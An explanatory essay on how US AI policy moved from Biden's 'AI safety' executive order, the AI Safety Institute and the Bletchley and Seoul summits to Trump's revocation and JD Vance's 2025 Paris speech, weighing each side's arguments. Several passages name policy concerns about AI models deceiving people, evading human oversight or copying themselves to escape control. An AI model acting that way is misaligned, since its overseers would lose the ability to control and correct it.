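# JD Vance's 2025 Paris AI speech and the US government's break with "AI safety"

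## What did the US government mean by "AI safety" before 2025?

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. From October 2023 to January 2025, US President Joe Biden's administration ran much of its AI policy under that name. Biden signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, his Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute to test models, and American officials signed joint statements on AI risk at summits in Britain and South Korea. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and in July the White House published an Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*.

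Since the 2025 break, people have disagreed about whether the government gave up its work on AI risk or mainly the term "AI safety." This is hard to settle partly because officials had used the term so loosely. Many specialists used it to mean preventing disasters, such as a model helping someone build a weapon or escaping its operators' control. Biden's officials meant that too, but also preventing biased decisions, false information and other harms that AI was already doing to ordinary people.

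### The Biden order

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, which needs no vote in Congress and can be withdrawn by a later president. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (the Biden order) on 30 October 2023. In the text, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), he warned that irresponsible use of AI could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, displace workers, stifle competition and endanger national security.

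Eight principles follow, and only one opens with safety. Under it, Biden called for standardized evaluations (structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves) before systems go into use. He also asked agencies to address dangers in biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The same paragraph ends with a promise of labels that would let Americans identify AI-made content. Discrimination is covered in a separate paragraph on equity and civil rights, and privacy in another. The other principles cover competition, workers, consumers, the government's own use of AI and American leadership abroad.

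Biden's executive order on AI defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), is trained on broad data, is useful in many settings, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws on a scale that enables powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse. Such models are roughly what others call frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Biden required their developers to report safety-test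 results to the government.

Biden said he put so much into one document because the country could not enjoy the benefits of AI without reducing its risks, which would take a coordinated effort across the whole government. There was probably a practical reason too. Congress had passed no general law on AI, so an executive order was the available tool, and the concerns of security officials, unions and civil rights groups all went into it. The order also defined "red-teaming", the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws, as a search for both discriminatory outputs and potential misuse, so a single round of testing could in principle cover both.

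In practice, the order's effects extended beyond weapons. Defense One (2024) reported that by July 2024 the order had led to guidance on guardrails for the government's use of AI in areas such as benefits, and to a final rule applying nondiscrimination requirements in health programs to AI systems.

### Harris's "full spectrum"

The order addressed civil rights and safety in separate paragraphs. Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris linked the two in a speech at the US embassy in London, the day before she attended a British summit on AI safety. She did so deliberately; a White House background note, preserved by The American Presidency Project (2023), lists "Defining AI Safety" among the speech's goals.

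Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons, which people often call existential threats because they could endanger humanity's survival. She then asked whether other harms are not also existential for those they affect. Her examples were an elderly man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a father sent to prison because of biased facial recognition, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, and a democracy whose citizens cannot tell fact from fiction. She concluded that governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk" to define AI safety.

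Harris's argument is a reasonable case for acting on all these harms, since several were already happening and the weapons were still a prospect. It is a weaker case for giving them all one name, because someone could agree with her about facial recognition and still think wrongful arrests call for different experts, laws and tests than engineered viruses do.

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a federal body whose members included executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia and a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made a better argument for the broad meaning in May 2024. Its *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) drew on safety engineering in older industries. Investigators of the Quebec Bridge collapse, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had to examine organizations and people as well as steel and reactors, and the committee thought the same would hold for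 AI. One of its examples is a self-driving car that fails to recognize pedestrians with darker skin, a bias that is itself a safety failure.

The committee said that "AI safety is expansive" and advised the government's testing body to cover near-term and long-term risks from both weak systems and frontier models. It also conceded that the evidence for catastrophic risk was largely speculative at the time. Its reasoning works well for the car but less well for misinformation, where people disagree about what counts as harm and the speaker may have a constitutional right to speak.

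### The AI Safety Institute

Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) in her London speech. The Commerce Department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. Biden's order did not name the institute, but it assigned tasks to Commerce and NIST, and the department created AISI to help carry them out.

The remit of the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) followed the broad meaning of "AI safety." The announcement *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) put the evaluation of the most advanced models first, but also gave AISI the job of developing standards for authenticating AI-made content. *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), from the standards organization ANSI, described risks ranging from national security and public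 safety to individual rights. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director. Within a year of the order, the Commerce Department counted about 280 members in a consortium it had formed around the institute's work.

AISI made its most concrete gain on 29 August 2024, when it announced agreements with Anthropic and with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding giving the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. Government and company researchers would work together on ways to evaluate capabilities and safety risks and to reduce those risks. AISI also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

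Access before release mattered most because it gave government testers a chance to find a dangerous ability while the company could still address it. The company then decided for itself how to respond. NIST described a framework for cooperation and mentioned no power to delay or forbid a model's release.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The summit Harris was visiting was held at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had called it to discuss frontier AI in particular. Chan and Lawless (2023), in *UK summit tackles the risks from cutting-edge AI*, reported for the Associated Press that delegates agreed to work together on potentially "catastrophic" risks, while Harris pressed for more action on AI right away.

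Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or problems in keeping a model aligned with human intent. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration also covers the other meaning of "AI safety", with passages on fairness, privacy, bias and deceptive content. The signatories committed to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing their own policies in response, but accepted no binding rules.

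A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists leaders from ten countries and the European Union, but not China, along with companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at the next summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The declaration gave innovation and inclusivity equal standing with safety as goals, an early sign that the summits were moving away from safety alone. It also backed cooperation among the new national safety institutes. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* records that Raimondo used the occasion to announce a global network of these institutes.

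Ministers made more specific promises on the second day. In their statement, reprinted in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), 27 countries and the EU said that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to develop proposals for the thresholds at which such risks become severe before the next summit, in Paris. The United States signed. China joined the discussions, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list it among the signatories.

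Sixteen companies made a separate voluntary pledge in Seoul to publish how they assess the risks of their models and which risks they consider intolerable. According to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024), in the most extreme cases they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep those risks below their thresholds. The companies would set the thresholds themselves.

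By mid-2024 the United States had endorsed a statement with a fairly narrow account of severe risk, built around weapons and loss of control. But the statement's section on safety opens with the "full spectrum" of AI risks, to use Harris's phrase.

### The pledge to repeal

In December 2023, months before the Seoul meeting, Trump told a rally in Iowa that he would cancel the Biden order on his first day back in office and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens" (Lovelace, 2024). The Republican Party (2024) also promised to repeal the order in its platform of 8 July, in a two-sentence passage in the chapter on the economy. The party called the order "dangerous" and complained that it held back innovation and brought "Radical Leftwing ideas" into AI development. Republicans promised to support AI based on free speech and "Human Flourishing" instead.

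They did not say which provisions they meant, but the two complaints seem to fit different parts of the order. The charge of hindering innovation fits the demands on developers, such as reporting safety tests. "Radical Leftwing ideas" fits the passages on equity, bias and disinformation much better than it fits checking whether a chatbot will help someone make nerve gas.

The order's paragraph on safety gives little basis for the worry about censorship. In it, Biden promised to help people see whether AI had made a piece of content, and labeling content does not remove it. Harris's speech gave critics stronger grounds, because she listed misinformation as a safety problem but did not say what the government intended to do about false speech.

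The broad definition came to hurt the people who had argued for it. A critic could attack "AI safety" as speech control, citing Harris's list. A defender could reply that safety meant keeping amateurs away from biological weapons and keeping models under human control, citing the definition of a dual-use model. Both would be describing real policy. Because Biden had put it all in one order, repealing that order would also remove its weapons provisions, to which the Republicans had stated no objection.

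Some supporters of repeal cared more about how the rules were made. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the pledge an unsurprising backlash and said the White House should not have made AI law "by executive decree" (R Street Institute, *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*). Time found AI experts who were worried by the pledge. Fortune (2024) noted that month that AI was not yet among voters' top concerns, so most were probably not following the argument.

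Three men did much to shape the policy that followed. JD Vance, a former venture capitalist and then a senator from Ohio, became Trump's running mate in July 2024. That month Improve the News (2024), a news-summary site, quoted him as warning that AI regulations would "make it actually harder for new entrants" to innovate, a concern close to regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. David Sacks, a technology investor and former PayPal executive, became Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Michael Kratsios, the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, returned as the president's science adviser. When Trump ordered the Action Plan on 23 January 2025, he assigned the writing to the national security adviser and to the offices that Sacks and Kratsios would fill (Federal Register, 2025).

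## What did revoking the Biden order change?

Trump signed two orders affecting AI in his first four days back in office, and even official sources confuse them. The first, signed on 20 January 2025, revoked the Biden order. The second, Executive Order 14179, signed on 23 January, set a new national AI policy and started a review of what agencies had done under the Biden order. Neither directly cancelled the rules, guidance and surveys that agencies had already issued. Some lapsed, some continued, and the administration rewrote others within months.

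### Two orders in four days

Trump revoked the Biden order in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), where it was number 59 of 78 orders and memoranda on subjects from Covid-19 to offshore drilling. He opened with complaints about diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism", and gave no specific reason for revoking the AI order. He also told two of his policy directors to review everything agencies had done under the 78 documents and to rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate".

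Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gave the reasoning for the revocation. It made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order uses the word "safe" only when it cites the title of Biden's order. Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan and told them to start reviewing immediately everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy, or propose doing so, and to grant any exemptions the law allowed in the meantime. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Trump did not say which existing policies were hindering AI. He did name two memoranda on the government's own use of AI, and gave his budget office 60 days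 to revise them.

Executive Order 14179 has no working clause that revokes anything, and it refers to the Biden order as already "revoked". The White House nevertheless credited it with the revocation in a fact sheet. Trump repeated this in a December 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he wrote that under Executive Order 14179 he had revoked "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry". The claim has some basis, since he announced in the opening of Executive Order 14179 that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives".

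Trump's order of 20 January 2025 revoked Biden's AI order. Trump confirmed this in a letter of 17 March 2025 to the Speaker of the House, which the White House document reproduces. He sent the letter because Biden had used the AI order to amend an older declaration of a national emergency over cyberattacks, and the law on such emergencies calls for reports to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also gives 20 January as the date of the revocation.

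A policy database entry from the OECD (2026) still misdescribes Executive Order 14179. It dates the order to 20 January and lists among its provisions the immediate revocation of the Biden order and "all actions taken under it". The date is a minor error, but the phrase "all actions" is a bigger one because it suggests that everything agencies built under Biden ended at once.

### Why one signature was enough

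Biden's order took effect on his signature alone, so Trump could end it with his own. A published regulation is harder to remove, as the administration found with a separate Biden policy, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department issued that rule in January 2025, requiring licenses to export advanced chips and the weights, or parameters, of the most advanced models. That May, under Trump, the department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. A year later Congress's audit office, GAO, reviewed that decision. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO concluded that the press release was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. Pillsbury considered the Diffusion Rule still legally in effect.

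Much of the work under the Biden order also had legal support elsewhere, so when Trump revoked the order, he withdrew a president's instruction to use these powers but left the powers in place. The Commerce Department's power to demand information from companies comes from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to keep American industry ready to support national defense. The guidance on government use of AI drew on two acts of Congress, the AI in Government Act and the Advancing American AI Act. The AI Safety Institute also outlived the order.

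Agencies had also carried out many of the order's instructions before Trump revoked it, and revoking it did not undo the reports they had already written. In *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), lawyers at the firm Wiley noted that, by the Biden administration's account, agencies had met the order's goals by the end of 2024, apart from a few with 2025 deadlines. The lawyers also noted that Trump had left in place two other Biden orders involving AI, one on infrastructure and one on cybersecurity. He revoked the infrastructure order in July 2025, according to the notes to the US Code that CounselStack reproduces.

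Neither president's order could change state law, so companies still had to follow state AI laws after the revocation. Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* described states filling the gap that Congress had left. Colorado and Illinois had passed laws against algorithmic discrimination in hiring, and California had passed several laws on generative AI.

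### What became of each duty

| Duty | What it required | Position on 20 January 2025 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on training runs and safety tests | Developers of the largest models and owners of the largest computing clusters had to report to Commerce under the Defense Production Act | In effect, through a mandatory survey in January 2024 | Lapsed as a standing instruction; the Act remains |
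| Commerce's proposed reporting rule | Companies would have reported every quarter | Proposed in September 2024, never in effect | Unfinished; still on Commerce's agenda in September 2025 |
| NIST guidance | NIST had to write guides on generative AI, secure software and red-teaming, and start work on evaluations | Mostly complete, and voluntary for companies | Survived the revocation, subject to the review under Executive Order 14179 |
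| Rules on agencies' own use of AI | Agencies had to appoint AI officers and manage risks to rights and safety | In effect, through memoranda M-24-10 and M-24-18 | Rewritten in April 2025 as M-25-21 and M-25-22, with most duties intact |
| Screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders | The White House science office had to write a screening framework, and research funders had to make grantees buy from sellers that follow it | Framework published; condition on grants yet to start | Trump ordered a revision in May 2025 |

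Biden's order gave NIST 270 days to write companions to its general AI risk management framework and its secure software framework. It also required the agency to produce guidelines for red-teaming dual-use models. Companies could ignore all of this guidance without penalty, so revoking the order did not free them from any obligation. NIST also did not need a presidential order to leave the documents up.

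Screening of DNA and RNA orders depended more on continued instructions. Laboratories order custom DNA and RNA from commercial suppliers, and someone could obtain part of a dangerous virus this way. In the Federal Register text of his executive order, Biden warned that AI could substantially increase this risk. He asked the science office for a framework that would "encourage" suppliers to check both the sequences and the customers. Agencies that fund life-science research would require grantees to buy only from suppliers that follow the framework. The Department of Homeland Security was to stress-test the suppliers' checks.

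Without the order, nobody had a presidential instruction to carry out the later steps. On 5 May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research, which told the science office to revise or replace the framework. He evidently still wanted some form of screening, which is consistent with the Republicans not mentioning the weapons provisions when they promised repeal.

### Reports on the largest training runs

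The reporting duty bound AI companies more directly than any other part of the order. Developers had to tell Commerce about planned and current training, who held a model's weights, how they protected the training and the weights from theft, and how the model had performed in red-teaming. Until NIST wrote its guidance, the red-teaming results had to cover a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use tools to influence real or virtual events, and copy itself.

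Biden's order defined dual-use models by what they could do, but nobody can measure that before training a model. The order therefore used computing power as a provisional trigger for reporting. Developers had to report any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners had to report a computing cluster if its machines were in one data center, had fast connections between them, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

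A cluster running exactly at that limit, 10²⁰ operations per second, would need 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs fall short of the theoretical maximum, and at 40 percent of it the same run would take about 29 days. At full speed, the cluster would pass the biological limit of 10²³ operations in 1,000 seconds, or less than 17 minutes.

Commerce sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In a statement quoted by Fox News, the Biden White House announced that companies "now must share" this information. Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025) described a duty to share test results before a model's public release. Biden had asked for reports "on an ongoing basis" and had not required government approval before a release.

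The survey was a one-time exercise, so in September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a company would have to notify the department if it planned to start a training run or build a cluster above the limits within the next six months. It would then have 30 days to answer the department's questions. After reporting, a company with no new activity would have to keep confirming this for seven quarters. The department promised to keep the answers confidential.

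Commerce justified the rule mainly on defense grounds. It wanted to know whether American companies were building models the military could use, whether those models were reliable, and whether an enemy could sabotage them. It also wanted warning of dangerous abilities that hostile governments or terrorists might exploit. Commerce emphasized defense partly for legal reasons, because the Defense Production Act covers the country's industrial capacity.

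In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) argued against using computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The general difficulty is that a threshold picks out expensive models, and a cheaper one may be just as good at finding software flaws. But a company knows in advance how much computing power it will use, and an official can check the figure. Any test of a model's ability would come too late for a government that wanted notice of training runs.

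When Trump revoked the order, the proposed rule lost one of the three authorities Commerce had cited for it. The other two, the Defense Production Act and a 2012 executive order delegating powers under it, could still support a survey of AI companies. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows the rule still on the department's regulatory agenda in September 2025, at the "final rule stage". This is weak evidence that officials meant to finish the rule, because the entry lacks the asterisk that marks new items and was probably carried over from an earlier agenda.

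### The government's own use of AI

The rules for agencies dealt most directly with the harms that Harris had wanted to include in AI safety, such as a faulty algorithm that makes someone lose their health plan. M-24-10, which Biden's Office of Management and Budget issued in March 2024, required agencies to name chief AI officers and to follow minimum practices wherever AI could affect people's rights or safety. Biden's order had suggested that these practices might include checking the quality of data, looking for discriminatory effects, telling people about the use of AI and giving them a human to appeal to. M-24-18, from October 2024, covered how agencies buy AI systems.

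The same office, now under Trump, replaced both on 3 April 2025, about ten days after the deadline in Executive Order 14179. The White House presented the change as a break, writing in *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* that the new memoranda "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction". In the announcement (White House, 2025), Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed slow adoption on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

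Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, and is more convincing about agencies' duties. The budget office's memorandum M-25-21 merges "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one category, "high-impact AI". Agencies must still test such systems before use, write down their likely effects, monitor them and allow for human intervention. They can still grant waivers, but must now disclose them publicly. The chief AI officers, governance boards and public inventories of AI uses all remain. The memorandum, reproduced in AGORA's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), also tells agencies to favor AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient", and to stop using a high-impact system if they cannot reduce its risks properly.

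Some rules did change. The deadline for agencies to comply or stop using a system moved from 1 December 2024 to April 2026. The list of presumed high-impact uses no longer mentions election infrastructure or copying a person's likeness without consent, both related to the dispute over misinformation. The Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) is stricter than its predecessor in one respect. As Brookings notes, a vendor now needs an agency's explicit consent before it can use the agency's non-public data to train AI that it sells commercially. Under the memo, agencies should also favor American AI.

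The continuity is partly due to Trump's own first-term policy. His 2020 executive order set out principles for trustworthy AI in government, and Biden built on them. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that M-25-21 resembles Biden's guidance but describes it as more flexible and more dependent on each agency. That could matter a good deal in practice, because two agencies can apply the same testing and monitoring requirements with very different amounts of care. Brookings also warns that much depends on whether agencies write the requirements into their contracts.

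### Did the order hold companies back?

The administration argued that Biden had burdened companies and put American leadership at risk. Biden's order contains better support for this argument than Trump offered. In it, Biden told the homeland security secretary to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might help with weapons. He asked officials to work toward making parts of NIST's voluntary framework mandatory for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. He also told Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models. Commerce could change the computing thresholds, and it expected the number of companies above them to grow. A company planning several years ahead could reasonably have seen the reporting requirements as the start of broader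 regulation.

Very little of the Biden order had reached private companies by January 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, classes the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, as applying mainly to the government. In its proposed reporting rule, published in the Federal Register, the Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all of them rich, would need a combined 5,000 hours a year to prepare the reports, about the work of two and a half full-time employees. Commerce also noted that the reporting threshold exceeded the computing power behind all or virtually all models then in use.

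The reply is convincing about the costs companies had already paid. It is weaker about where the order was heading, since the text included proposals for further regulation. But Trump could have dropped those proposals and kept the reports, which cost companies little and served national security, a goal he named three days after revoking the order. He never explained how quarterly reports from a few companies threatened American dominance in AI.

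Revoking the Biden order took away the government's ability to require companies to cooperate with testing. In June 2026, after Anthropic limited the release of a model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, Trump signed an order for the government to test new models. Some of the order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order, according to the Congressional Research Service. But the testing is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out its use to create any mandatory licensing, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

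## What did Vance argue in Paris, and do the arguments hold?

Trump ended the reporting duty on large AI models without explaining what harm it did. Vance came closer to an explanation on 11 February 2025, when he spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul meetings. He addressed a plenary session in the Grand Palais (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*). The speech lasted fifteen and a half minutes, and in the complete 2,364-word transcript (Roll Call, 2025, *Remarks*) he uses the word "safety" five times without defining it.

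Vance began by telling the audience that his subject was AI opportunity and not AI safety, the theme under which the first of these summits had met. He thought such gatherings were often "too self-conscious, too risk averse" about new technology. He then announced four points:

1. The administration would keep American AI "the gold standard" worldwide and make the United States the partner of choice for other countries and businesses.
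2. It would oppose "excessive regulation", which could kill the industry "just as it's taking off".
3. It would keep AI free from "ideological bias" and stop American AI from becoming a tool for "authoritarian censorship".
4. It would keep AI on a "pro-worker growth path" so that the technology creates jobs in the United States.

On American leadership, Vance promised that companies would build the most powerful systems in the United States with chips designed and manufactured there. This was an ambition, because factories in Taiwan made most of the advanced chips that American companies designed. He offered other countries a partnership if international rules helped the technology grow. Soon afterward he warned that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

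On workers, Vance said that AI "will never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who talk about replacement "really miss the point". As evidence, he said that the most immediate uses of AI in law, medicine and manufacturing almost all supplement people's work. Immediate uses are weak evidence for a claim about what AI will never do. He also promised American workers a seat at the table in all major federal AI policy decisions.

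### Where the "hand-wringing" line falls

The speech's best-known sentence comes about seven minutes in, when Vance was talking about electricity. He said the AI industry needed reliable power and high-quality semiconductors, yet too many friendly countries were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids. The AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety," he said, but by building, from power plants to chip factories. He went on to praise people who work with their hands.

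In that setting, the sentence is mainly a claim about how countries win a race, and a fairly safe one, because a country could test every model perfectly and still fall behind for lack of electricity. But Vance presented safety and building as alternatives, and he gave no reason to think a government has to choose. A power plant needs engineers, permits and a great deal of money, while testing a model needs a small team of specialists and some computing time, so the two compete for little except politicians' attention.

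Vance may have had attention in mind, since near the end he said that his call for boldness did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters". The speech was therefore not a rejection of all safety work. But he did not say which concerns should stay, and in the next sentence he urged his audience to "catch lightning in a bottle". An official could not have learned from this remark whether to keep testing models for help with biological weapons.

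### Would early rules stop AI from developing?

Vance's case against regulating early goes roughly like this:

1. AI could bring a new industrial revolution, on a par with the steam engine.
2. That will happen only if developers take risks.
3. Too much regulation deters them, and it weighs most on small firms.
4. So governments should not restrict the development of AI now.

An argument against excessive regulation counts against a particular rule only if that rule does more harm than good. Vance did not try to show this for any AI safety rule. The laws he criticized by name were the European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data. He did not mention the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, or any provision of the Biden order.

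The GDPR does illustrate Vance's point about small firms. He said they face endless compliance costs or the risk of massive fines, and that some block European users instead. Compliance is harder on small firms because much of its cost is fixed. Legal work costing $200,000 would take a fifth of the revenue of a business earning $1 million a year, but 0.0002 percent of the revenue of one earning $100 billion.

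But the GDPR applies to almost any organization that handles Europeans' personal data, down to small online shops. The reporting rule that Commerce proposed under Biden would have applied to at most 15 companies, by the department's estimate. Vance's argument is fairly strong against rules that bind everyone who builds or uses AI, but much weaker against rules that bind only a few very rich developers, as the Biden order's main demands on private companies did.

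Vance also credited the United States' "open regulatory environment" with attracting investment. He said the world would spend roughly $700 billion on AI in 2028 and expected over half of it to go to the United States. The forecast cannot show that regulation is the reason, because the United States also has the largest capital markets and the leading chip designers and cloud companies. Investment also continued during the almost fifteen months of the AI boom when the Biden order was in force, but this is only modest evidence against Vance, because the order had required little of companies by then.

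The argument also leaves out the harm that waiting could do. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, recorded in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Democratic Senator Dick Durbin recalled that Congress had chosen to give the young internet industry "breathing space". He blamed that choice for child exploitation, bullying and drug sales on online platforms, and did not want to repeat it with AI. Senator Chris Coons thought the consequences of being late would be far greater with AI.

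Vance had his own complaint about how that policy turned out. At a Senate hearing in 2023, he compared social media companies that remove users for their opinions to a telephone company cutting off customers for "having the wrong political views". According to Roll Call's *Once a tech investor Vance is now Big Tech critic* (2024), he also spoke of curtailing Section 230, which shields these companies from lawsuits over what their users post. Congress wrote Section 230 in 1996 partly to keep regulation from holding back a new industry. Vance and Durbin disliked different results, but both thought that a permissive early law had left a few companies with too much freedom. In Paris, Vance did not explain why a permissive approach to AI would turn out differently.

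Some businesses also think regulation helps growth. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, told the 2023 hearing that trust was the company's "license to operate". When the White House asked for advice on its Action Plan in early 2025, the American Bankers Association offered banking as a model. IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* quotes the association's lawyer Ryan Miller, who credited compliance requirements and specialized supervisors with creating trust and "responsible innovation". Established banks may also like their rules because the rules make it hard to start a new bank, and Vance suspected large AI companies of favoring regulation for the same reason.

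### Do large companies want safety rules for their own protection?

In Paris, Vance asked who was "most aggressively demanding" regulation and answered that it was "very often" people with an incumbent's advantage in the market. His argument, with the step about costs filled in, is:

1. Large, established companies are often the ones asking for AI safety rules.
2. They can afford to comply, and smaller rivals may not be able to.
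3. So the rules they ask for may protect them from competition and do little for the public.
4. When such a company asks for a safety rule, governments should therefore ask whom it benefits.

Vance held this view before he was a candidate for vice president. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on privacy and AI on 11 July 2024, three days after the Republican platform promised to repeal the Biden order, he described chief executives who come to Congress to talk about "the terrible safety dangers of this new technology" and ask for fast regulation (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-732*). He feared that acting "under duress from the current incumbents" would help those companies at the consumer's expense. Axios (2024) reported the remarks that day and called him a leading contender to be Trump's running mate, so his comments were not free of campaign politics. Trump chose him four days later.

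Vance's tone at the hearing was more balanced than in Paris. He began by saying that several of AI's dangers worried him, such as more believable chatbots helping predators reach children. He called that a "legitimate concern" that others were using to justify too much regulation. Axios' *Where JD Vance stands on tech policy* (2024) lists him as a co-sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill to put new duties on online platforms.

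Morgan Reed, who testified for an association of small software developers, gave Vance the missing detail. He told the committee that companies with large compliance departments normally try to shape rules they know they can follow. Later in the hearing, he said that if a federal agency licensed large language models, the licenses would "just happen" to go to companies worth trillions of dollars. Republican Senator Eric Schmitt went further and alleged an "unholy alliance" between the Biden administration and big technology companies to shut out competitors.

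Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, had already made this argument in May 2023 in *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*, which called licensing "Sam Altman's regulatory moat". Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, and the best test of whether Vance was right is what OpenAI and other large companies asked for over the next two years.

Vance's description fits the May 2023 Senate hearing well. Altman asked for a new agency that could license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke those licenses. He also wanted developers to pass tests for dangerous abilities before releasing a model, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent experts to audit the results. Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

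The argument does not fit every company. IBM was far older and larger than OpenAI, but Montgomery asked Congress for different rules, which would regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk. She also preferred existing regulators to a new agency. Rules on uses might have suited IBM's business just as licensing might have suited OpenAI's, which is a reason to be suspicious of both proposals, but the incumbents did not all want the same rules.

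Many of the people asking for strict rules had no AI company to protect. Gary Marcus, a New York University professor who testified beside Altman, wanted a safety review like the one for new medicines. At the July 2024 hearing where Vance spoke, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, said companies should not "grade their own homework" and wanted public bodies to set the tests. She also accused large companies of lobbying for narrower rules, which is nearly the reverse of Vance's complaint.

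The first serious chance to make such rules binding law came in California in 2024, with a bill that OpenAI opposed. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to develop, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California’s AI Safety Bill*. Developers would have had to test them for catastrophic risks before release and be able to shut them down. The bill was close to what Altman had proposed the year before, but it did not require a license.

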